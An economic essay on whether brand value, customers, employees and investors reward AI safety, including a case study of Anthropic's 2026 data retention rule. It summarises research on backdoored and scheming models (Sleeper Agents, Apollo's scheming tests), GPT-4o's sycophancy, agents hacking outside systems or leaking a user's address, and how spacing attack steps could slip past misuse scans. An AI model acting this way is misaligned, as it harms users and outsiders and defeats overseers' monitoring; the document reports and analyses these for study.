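A hidden fault can even raise a brand's valuation. Suppose the company with $20 of economic profit secretly stops running a safeguard that costs $3. Sales stay the same and, ignoring tax, its profit rises to $23. If the analysts still attribute 30% of profit to the name, the brand's yearly earnings rise from $6 to $6.90, and its value from $60 to $69. The royalty method would give the same value as before, because revenue hasn't changed. Once the public found out, both valuations would probably fall.

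Safety testers can miss hidden faults as well. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training against examples that provoked bad behaviour made some models better at recognising the real trigger, so they seemed safe unless a tester happened to use it. The experiment shows that a model can pass many tests and still have a hidden fault, but not that such faults arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one. Still, a tester with access to the model has some chance of finding the fault before it does harm.

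Consultancies could ask people directly whether they consider a developer safe. Brand Finance already does something like this for sustainability. It estimates how much sustainability matters to buyers, scores how committed they believe a company to be, and calculates what share of the brand's value depends on that belief. A safety version would help estimate what a reputation for safety earns. But a developer that persuaded people its models were safe would score as well as one that had made them safe. Brand Finance warns that companies accused of exaggerating their environmental record can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in brand equity, which means their brands had that value while people believed the claims.

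### Popular models and embarrassing ones

Users' approval can reward behaviour that is bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because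 the other results were good.

A brand survey would probably have had the same weakness as the ratings, since people tend to like a product that tells them they are right. By September 2026, ChatGPT had risen to fifth in a brand loyalty ranking, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Leaps To No. 5 Brand In Loyalty* (2026). That loyalty might come from years of useful answers or from a model that is pleasant to talk to, and the rank alone doesn't distinguish between them. But public opinion also helped to correct the problem in April 2025, when the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it online and OpenAI responded within days. Milder flattery that pleased users without drawing mockery might have lasted much longer.

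Companies also use "safety" to mean something closer to good manners. In advertising, brand safety means keeping a company's ads away from content that would embarrass it. For a chatbot, it means the model doesn't use slurs, insult customers or recommend a competitor. Businesses have good reason to want this, and developers can sell it, so much of this work earns back its cost.

A model can fail badly at brand safety without doing much serious harm. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. The pictures embarrassed Google widely, but they don't appear to have put anyone in danger. In contrast, a polite, well-organised answer that helped someone grow a dangerous virus would not embarrass the developer until the person used the virus,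 and perhaps not even then if investigators never found the conversation.

The two kinds of safety overlap. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager does serious harm and damages its developer's reputation. Some tools, such as filters that screen a model's answers before the user sees them, help with both. But a filter for offensive words can miss a dangerous recipe written in neutral language, and a tester who counts only offensive answers won't notice the recipe either. If a developer reports that its new model produces 50% fewer unsafe answers, the figure means little unless the developer also explains which answers it counted as unsafe and how much harm they could have done.

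### When a safety score measures capability

Published safety scores can mislead buyers too, even when they are accurate. In 2024 Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* and tested whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured anything other than a model's capability. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each model. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

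Scores on several benchmarks closely matched capability. More capable models mostly did better on a test of moral knowledge and a widely used test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its scores on these tests improve and announce progress on safety without doing any extra safety work. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. On other benchmarks, resistance to jailbreaks didn't reliably improve with capability, and more capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

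One could object that a safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores closely follow capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers, people who rely on them are better off, whatever the reason for the improvement. But readers can then infer almost nothing from the score about how much the developer invested in safety. That requires comparing the model with others of similar capability, which is why the study recommended that benchmark designers report how closely their results follow capability.

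Ren also led a 2025 study, *The MASK Benchmark*, that measured honesty separately from knowledge. It first asked a model neutrally what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, for example by telling it to defend a company's false claim. The study counted an answer as a lie when it contradicted the model's earlier one, so sincere mistakes didn't count. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The older truthfulness test had largely missed this difference, because a model can do well on it by knowing more, even if it is just as willing to lie.

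Some safety properties may get worse as models improve. In June 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that more capable models were better at scheming in its tests, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. This was partly due to ability, since a weak model may try to deceive people and fail. The newer results don't support the idea that safety scores only track capability. The relationship depends on the property, and combining the scores can hide it. If a new model's truthfulness score rises from 70 to 90 while its resistance to misuse falls from 70 to 60, its average rises from 70 to 75, even though the model has become easier to misuse.

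A developer that wants to improve its reputation can choose which of these scores to advertise. It has the most reason to advertise those that rise with capability, because it would pay for a more capable model anyway. A brand built partly on such scores could gain value through honest reporting even if the developer spent nothing extra to protect people outside the company.

### What a brand figure can indicate

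A brand valuation can indicate roughly how much a company would lose if people stopped caring about its name. It is most useful for comparing brands or years within one ranking, because the method stays the same. Kantar's figures suggest that ChatGPT's name was worth considerably more than Claude's in 2026, and that both had become valuable quickly. Evidence of a large change is stronger when different methods produce similar results. For example, Brand Finance estimated that Tesla's brand lost 36% of its value, and Interbrand estimated a loss of almost 38%. Brand Finance linked the decline partly to controversies and a loss of trust.

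Brand value can also help estimate how much a developer would pay to protect its name. If a neglected safeguard created a 1% chance each year of a scandal that destroyed the brand, preventing it would be worth about 1% of the brand's value a year. For OpenAI, that would be $141 million using Brand Finance's figure and about $1.7 billion using Kantar's figure for ChatGPT. These amounts exclude fines, lawsuits and the loss of customers who would leave for reasons other than the name, so OpenAI might have reason to pay more. The two estimates differ twelvefold, so neither is precise enough to set a safety budget, but on either estimate OpenAI could probably justify spending a great deal to avoid such a scandal.

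## Whether customers, staff and investors reward safety

Anthropic told investors that its reputation for safety attracts business customers, and its leaders have said that the market rewards safer products. They have a good case. Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can control matters a great deal for Anthropic, which gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026). In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Rolfes called safety "central to its brand" and counted keeping customers' trust among Anthropic's main hurdles.

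Anthropic gained many large customers in a year when it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models and admitted that the models had broken into other organisations' systems. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company by October 2026, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

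Customers may have chosen Claude because it is good at writing code, not because they value safety. If customers are buying safety, they should stay with a careful developer when a rival releases a better model, and leave a careless one even if its model is excellent. If they are buying coding ability, sales should rise and fall with the quality of each release.

The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers reward safety, because Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks this was because users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions a possible summer lull and customers' objections to Anthropic storing their data, which it does to detect misuse. This is one commentator's view, and a shortage of chips also held Anthropic back. But if he is right, many customers chose the better model, and some disliked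 a safety measure enough to buy less.

Total revenue is also a poor guide to what a typical customer wants. The New Republic reports that two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If one of them doubled its spending for its own reasons, total revenue would jump even if demand from the other 12,000 clients hadn't changed.

### Asking buyers what they would pay

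Surveys about money are more informative than surveys that ask managers whether they care about AI safety, because managers can say yes without committing to anything. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% of them reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Bain's finding was about savings rather than safety, but companies that doubt AI is worth the money probably won't be eager to pay extra to protect people outside the company.

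A choice experiment could separate safety from coding ability. Researchers show each buyer pairs of invented models that differ at random in price, coding score and how often they take harmful actions nobody asked for. The buyer picks one from each pair. After thousands of choices, the researchers can estimate how much weight buyers give to each feature. Suppose the result is:

value to the buyer = 0.10 × coding score − 0.50 × price per task in dollars − 0.25 × harmful actions per 10,000 tasks

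Dividing each weight by the weight on price converts it into money. One more point of coding score is worth 0.10 / 0.50 = $0.20 per task, and one fewer harmful action per 10,000 tasks is worth 0.25 / 0.50 = $0.50. Buyers would therefore give up 2.5 points of coding score for that much extra safety. In the standard statistical model for such choices, if two models differed only by that one harmful action, about 56% of buyers would pick the safer one:

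1 / (1 + e^−0.25) ≈ 0.56

The experiment would need separate questions about damage to the buyer's own files and damage to a stranger's server, because a single question about "safety" would hide any difference in what buyers would pay to prevent each. If the weight on harm to strangers were only 0.02, buyers would pay 4 cents per task to prevent it.

Even a well-designed experiment on buyers' willingness to pay for safety has two weaknesses. People are often more generous with imaginary money than with a real budget. Participants are also told how often each model misbehaves, which buyers seldom know when they sign a contract, so the experiment measures what they would pay for safety if they had that information.

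Consumers' actual choices don't suggest that safety matters much to them. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported on whether ten chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. Claude was one of two that consistently refused, and the only one that tried to talk the user out of it. But Meta's agent Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store within days of its launch in September, although Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test. In one reported case, Muse accepted a low offer for something a user was selling and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user. Many people may have installed Muse without having heard about any of this, though, so its success doesn't show that they knowingly accepted the risk.

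### After the dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused terms that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier. The refusal counts as safety investment to the extent that Anthropic gave up sales to prevent dangerous uses.

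The dispute was still in court when Anthropic went public. In August a district court largely agreed with Anthropic that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the supplier designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports.

Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) meanwhile rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion by late May. The company also made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

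This shows that the dispute didn't cripple Anthropic, but it doesn't show that customers rewarded it for its stand. If the ban cost $1 billion a year in government work, the loss would be $250 million a quarter, or about 2% of the $11.6 billion that Anthropic took in during the second quarter. Revenue was growing so fast that neither a loss of that size nor an equal gain from customers who admired the refusal would be noticeable in the total.

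A better test would compare companies that do a lot of work for the Pentagon with similar companies that don't. If only the Pentagon contractors cut back on Claude after February, government pressure was probably the cause. If spending on Claude rose unusually fast among companies without government work, in weeks when Anthropic released nothing new, admiration would be a more plausible explanation.

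The refusal could also put off customers who worry that Anthropic will later forbid something lawful they want to do, though others might see a supplier that keeps its word under pressure. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. It added that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

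### Sales after the 2026 incidents

Between July and September 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the disclosures to July 21 for OpenAI, July 30 for Anthropic, August 5 for Meta and September 18 for Google. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed three break-ins from May after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

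If customers punish such failures, Anthropic's third-quarter sales should show some sign of it. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives the final figure for that quarter, which is slightly above the $16.8 billion first reported. The first-quarter figure below is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
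|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about 145% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth slowed sharply in the quarter of the disclosures, but it had to slow at some point, since four more quarters at 145% would have taken quarterly revenue above $400 billion by mid-2027. Weaker models and scarce chips also explain the slowdown better than a reaction to three break-ins whose victims Anthropic didn't name. Sales then seem to have kept rising. The run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026). Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so one busy month can raise it considerably.

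The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. Press reports put its annual recurring revenue at over $40 billion in August. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion, which would mean growth of about 75% in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. But The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which a source put it at $50 billion in October, with $70 billion expected by the end of the year. That would mean growth of about 25% since August. Someone may have mistaken the forecast for the current figure, or the reports may define revenue differently. OpenAI was also seeking money from investors and had reason to present its growth favourably.

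Neither figure rules out that the incidents reduced OpenAI's sales, because other changes may have raised sales at the same time. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage. If revenue would have reached $55 billion by October without the incidents, they cost OpenAI $5 billion a year even though sales were rising.

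Customers who were alarmed by the Hugging Face attack also had few alternatives, since OpenAI's main rivals disclosed similar failures within two months. A company on a long contract might not be able to leave until it expired. Some of the cost wouldn't appear in these sales figures. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about unauthorised behaviour, giving up or postponing whatever that model would have earned.

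The victims were mostly outsiders, so the theory of reputation would also predict weak punishment. A better test would be an incident in which one developer's agent seriously harmed that developer's own customers while rival models had caused no such harm.

### Staff who leave and staff who join

AI researchers have sometimes given up good jobs over safety. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't on a path to develop AI safely, and the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in 2024. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it had added advertising to the free version of ChatGPT. She argued that the company risked copying social media by designing its product to hold people's attention.

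Anthropic lost a researcher in a similar way in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning seems to have cost him a lot of money. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest by more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several other prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months.

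A resignation over safety is more convincing than a survey answer because the person gives something up. But a few departures from a company of 5,300 people don't make it hard to build models. They can even weaken safety, because the people most willing to quit over it are often the ones who would have argued for it in meetings.

The publicity from a resignation may matter more than the lost labour. Amodei responded to Coxon's resignation with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Those 100 alone are about 2% of its employees, and they could have worked on improving its products instead. Coxon's resignation wasn't the only cause, since it came in the middle of the summer's incidents.

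It is harder to tell whether a reputation for safety helps a developer hire, though it probably helps with people who are worried about AI. CNA describes a widespread belief among Anthropic's researchers that AI needs to be developed by responsible people. But Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. Someone who joins for the mission may willingly spend years making Claude better at coding because they think the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead. In that case, the reputation helps Anthropic commercially without necessarily making its models safer.

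Measuring how much a developer's safety record attracts staff would require records of job offers, which developers keep private. It would be good evidence if candidates usually chose the developer they considered safer when two offers paid the same, or accepted $50,000 less to work there. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. Anthropic's listing has made past choices almost impossible to interpret, because many people would join a company for that much money whatever they thought of its safety record.

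Those shares also give employees a reason to dislike expensive safety decisions. A researcher whose savings are mostly in Anthropic stock loses money if delaying a model lowers the share price. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company could cloud safety decisions, such as whether to postpone a risky model.

### Investors and the share price

Anthropic told investors that safety could cost them money. It warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that its public positions on AI safety could provoke a political backlash. It also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News reports.

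Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which it priced at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, raising $81.3 billion. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Founders would keep a majority of the ordinary votes, so buyers also accepted that they couldn't outvote them to end a costly safety policy.

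Anthropic's high price doesn't show that investors are paying for safety. In early October, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to as little as $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in November. The Paypers' account of these changes doesn't mention safety.

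The shares kept moving with the market after trading began. On the second day they fell as much as 14% during a wider sell-off, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). On November 25 they dropped to $73.85 while the Nasdaq Composite was down as much as 4.6%. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck, concluded that newly listed shares like these move more with their sector than with news about the companies themselves.

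The best evidence that investors reward safety came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Despite the likely cost of the delay, Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

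Across roughly 13 billion shares, the rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value, more than two years of sales at October's pace. It is hard to believe that investors valued six weeks of extra safety work that highly.

Investors had other reasons to buy that day. A later Aktiencheck article, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), reports that the index provider MSCI had added Anthropic to its main world indexes, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. An analyst had also forecast strong revenue growth, and Anthropic published research on how AI could help break modern encryption. The shares rose another 8.3% on Thursday as the encryption research drew wider attention. They reached $126 on Friday, when a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets sent most other AI shares down.

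Economists use event studies to separate a company's news from general market movements. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from its actual return on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift and b is how strongly the share follows the market. If a is zero, b is 2 and the market rises by 1%, a 15.9% gain leaves an abnormal return of 13.9%. Researchers usually estimate a and b from months of trading. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, falling 8.5% on one day and rising 11% on another, so nobody could estimate a and b with any confidence.

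An event study measures the effect of everything investors learned on a given day, so researchers would need many safety delays announced on days with little other news. Anthropic is the first of the specialised frontier developers to list its shares. Google's parent company and Meta have traded for years, but a break-in by one of their models is minor compared with their advertising income, so it might not visibly move their share prices even if investors cared about it.

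Investors could also have liked the delay for reasons unrelated to safety. They may have concluded that Anthropic was far enough ahead that a delay would do it little harm, or that the next model was unusually powerful. Amodei's essay also called for rules that would slow down every frontier developer, which could protect a company already near the front. Investors may instead have thought the extra work would prevent an expensive scandal. In that case they would be rewarding safety, but only for preventing harm that Anthropic itself would pay for.

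Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it does that on a quiet day, after a rival has released a better model, the share price will show more clearly how much safety investors are willing to pay for.

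## A worked case: Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, to look for misuse spread over many conversations. It expected customers to dislike the rule. Less than six months later, it released a replacement that lets business customers hold the data themselves. Outsiders rarely see a safety measure, the developer's forecast of its commercial cost, and a rival's response within a few months of each other.

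The rule covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the change affected only organisations with zero data retention, under which the developer discards each request and answer after processing them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated and that they could not opt out. Anthropic had been considering such a change since at least April, when it completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

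### Why some customers want nothing kept

Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or reports on a drug's side effects. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a supplier keeps copies of data, these companies also have to notify their own customers about each new firm that holds their data, update contracts, and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing it.

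Anthropic had tried to limit the intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, its staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that prevented copying, and a log recorded every access. But these limits don't help a lawyer who isn't allowed to show a document to any outsider. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concluded that customers had objected only to who would do the reviewing, never to review itself.

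### Why checking single requests isn't enough

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. An attacker might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what the company's security tools can detect in another. Other attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker whose plan requires five kinds of request, and 10% of ordinary programmers make each kind in a given month. One such request makes an account ten times as likely to belong to an attacker, but the chance is still only about one in 10,000, so blocking accounts at that point would mostly affect honest people. If the same account makes all five, and ordinary programmers make them independently of one another, the chance rises to about 50%. Real requests aren't independent, since a company's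 own security team might make all five in an afternoon, so someone would still have to investigate. But a system that discards each request after checking it can't detect that the same account made all five.

Stolen accounts are especially hard to spot this way, because a thief's requests can resemble an employee's. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them. Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

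### Anthropic's forecast and OpenAI's offer

In the same risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also saw "real risks to our business success", particularly if its rivals didn't adopt something similar. It was still prepared to forgo sales for safety. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

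Customers reacted much as Anthropic had predicted. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names Microsoft among the companies that reacted to the rule. If Microsoft is one of Anthropic's two largest clients, as people widely believe, its objections would have been hard to ignore.

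Anthropic limited the damage by exempting its Opus models. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the official list of models under the rule, still listed only Mythos and Fable models in late November. A bank that refused to have its data stored could therefore keep using Opus on its old terms. This saved some sales, but Anthropic still couldn't look for patterns in the bank's use of Opus.

OpenAI didn't adopt a similar rule. On August 19, five days after the risk report came out, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero data retention available for its most advanced models. Until then, OpenAI had checked these customers' interactions one by one. It now previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. If the software finds something, OpenAI learns the type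 and severity of the activity and can act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversations. Customers who appeal can choose to share evidence.

OpenAI's promise also had limits. Under its terms as of late November, customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

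The day after OpenAI's post, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic was building something similar with more than 100 customers (The Stack, *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*). Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 together with Fable 5.1. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described the retention change and the lower prices as the launch's big win for customers.

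Anthropic's October prospectus listed losing customers over data retention as a business risk. Anthropic released an early version of the replacement system on November 23, four days after its shares began trading. The timing is weak evidence of shareholder influence, because Anthropic had promised in September to release the system in the fall.

### How the replacement works

The customer chooses whether to store its data in its own account with a cloud company or, as before, with Anthropic. A customer that uses its own account encrypts the data with its own keys and decides who may open it. Whenever an employee or an AI agent uses Fable, the prompt and the answer go into that account and stay there for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company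 keeps a copy after the transfer. The system works with Amazon's and Google's storage, and support for Microsoft's AI platform is still to come.

Software then searches the stored conversations for patterns. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, a Bloomberg report by Metz, describes "occasional 15-minute scans" by Anthropic software that the cloud company runs. The software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords or keys. It can also catch an agent that goes beyond its instructions, such as by breaking into a database.

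If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer an alert called a Safety Case, which describes the problem without including any prompts or answers. The customer's security team can check its own logs and decide what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but it can't read the conversations that triggered it. Under the June rule, its approved reviewers could have read them.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz he expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial". But customers now have to pay people to investigate the alerts, which is easier for a large bank than for a small company without a security team.

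### Two readings

One reading is that competition weakened a safeguard. The best evidence is that Anthropic began waiving retention before the replacement was ready. Less than three weeks after calling retention essential, it offered Fable to eligible customers without retaining their data. It didn't release even an early version of the replacement until almost 12 weeks later, and in late November it still allowed zero retention for some customers' internal business applications. Its filters on individual requests continued to work, but it had just described those filters as insufficient.

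The finished system also gives up some protection. When Anthropic's investigators found misuse, they used what they learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared it with authorities and other companies. They can't do this with conversations they aren't allowed to read, unless the customer shares them. An attacker who steals keys from two companies now leaves part of the evidence in each company's storage, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its software can combine the two parts. It also hasn't disclosed how far back each scan goes. If each scan covered 30 days, an attacker could keep any two steps from appearing in the same scan by waiting 31 days between them, although a five-step attack would then take about four months and the stolen keys might stop working before it ended.

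The customer may also have little reason to act on an alert. A bank will respond quickly if someone uses its stolen keys to attack it, but it might prefer not to investigate closely if its own agent has broken into an outsider's system, even though it could face legal trouble later. The replacement therefore protects best against harm that the customer would have paid to prevent anyway.

The other reading is that competition forced Anthropic to find a better design. Before June, customers with zero retention had no monitoring across conversations, and many of them refused the version Anthropic first offered. The replacement still keeps 30 days of data and searches for patterns. It may also handle some alerts better, because a bank's security team knows whether an employee had permission to probe a server, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. Eight members of a group that includes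 the security chiefs of the largest American banks helped work out the requirements, and a statement from Wells Fargo in Anthropic's announcement says the bank got "exactly what we asked for". Customers who helped design a product aren't neutral judges of it, but their willingness to use it matters, since the June rule had driven many of them away.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI influenced this. Anthropic could hardly have designed a system with more than 100 customers in the 13 days between OpenAI's post and Anthropic's announcement, so Douglas was probably right that the work had already started. OpenAI's offer may have affected the timing, or persuaded Anthropic to allow zero retention in the meantime. Either way, the pressure came from customers who could switch to another provider. Anthropic's margins were high, so thin margins had little to do with it.

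Judging by the public evidence, Anthropic weakened its protection for several months and then restored much of it. How much it restored depends on how many attacks the new system misses.

### What would decide between them

The most direct test would be to plant attacks. With customers' permission, testers could run the same 200 simulated attacks, each spread over many conversations, under three arrangements: checks on single requests only, the June rule, and the replacement. If S, J and R are the numbers of attacks that each arrangement stops, then:

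share of the June rule's added protection that survives = (R − S) / (J − S)

Suppose single-request checks stop 40 attacks, the June rule stops 160 and the replacement stops 150. The June rule then stops 120 more attacks than single-request checks, and the replacement stops 110 more, or 92% of that gain. That would strongly support the second reading. But if the software only detects those 110 attacks, and customers act in time on 60% of the alerts, the replacement stops 66 of them, or 55% of the gain. The testers would need to report separate results for attacks on the customer, attacks on outsiders and attacks split between several customers, because a good average could hide a failure in one of these groups.

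They would also have to consider what customers who reject a rule use instead. If a company refuses Fable, a thief can't steal its Fable account but might steal its Opus account or its account with another developer. The June rule would look worse if it mostly moved attacks to models that nobody monitored across conversations.

Real attacks would provide a second check. Whenever police, victims or security firms traced an attack to Claude, Anthropic could record which arrangement the account was under and whether the monitoring had raised an alert beforehand. A low number of alerts alone would be hard to interpret, since there might have been few attacks or the system might have missed them.

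Anthropic's own figures have this problem. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and every case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and credits their safeguards. That may be right, but Fable was available for less than three of those nine months, and many businesses had refused to use it. When customers hold their own data, Anthropic can no longer search past conversations for attacks it missed unless the customers help, and a bank has little reason to publicise a break-in that its security team was too slow to stop.

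## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic expected its data retention rule to hurt its business most if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, and OpenAI didn't. Other safety measures can have the same problem, since a developer that adopts one alone may lose sales to rivals.

### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two similar developers, A and B, share $100 of yearly profit before safety costs. Proper safety work costs each $10. A developer that does this work alone releases its models later and loses $15 of profit to the other. Each developer that skips the work adds a risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and this risk costs A and B an average of $8 each per year.

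| | B pays for safety | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for safety** | A $40, B $40 | A $17, B $57 |
| **A skips it** | A $57, B $17 | A $34, B $34 |

A earns $17 more by skipping, whatever B does. It earns $57 instead of $40 if B pays, and $34 instead of $17 if B skips. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn $34 each, though they would each earn $40 if both paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears could lead developers to drop their classifiers. The table leaves out harm to outsiders because that harm doesn't affect what either company earns.

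Now let safety attract buyers, so that a developer that pays alone gains $15 of profit from the other instead of losing it.

| | B pays for safety | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for safety** | A $40, B $40 | A $47, B $27 |
| **A skips it** | A $27, B $47 | A $34, B $34 |

A now earns more by paying for the safety work whether or not B pays, and the same is true for B. This could hold even if customers cared less about safety. The work costs a developer $10 and reduces its own expected accident losses by $8, so it will pay if doing so wins more than $2 of profit from its rival.

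Buyers can only reward safety if they know which developers are careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this with two developers who share a market in proportion to their speed. A careless developer earns nothing if buyers find out. If the market is worth $100, safety costs $10 and a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast, then a developer with a careful rival earns $40 by being careful and $60 by being careless without getting caught. Being careful earns more on average when the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three.

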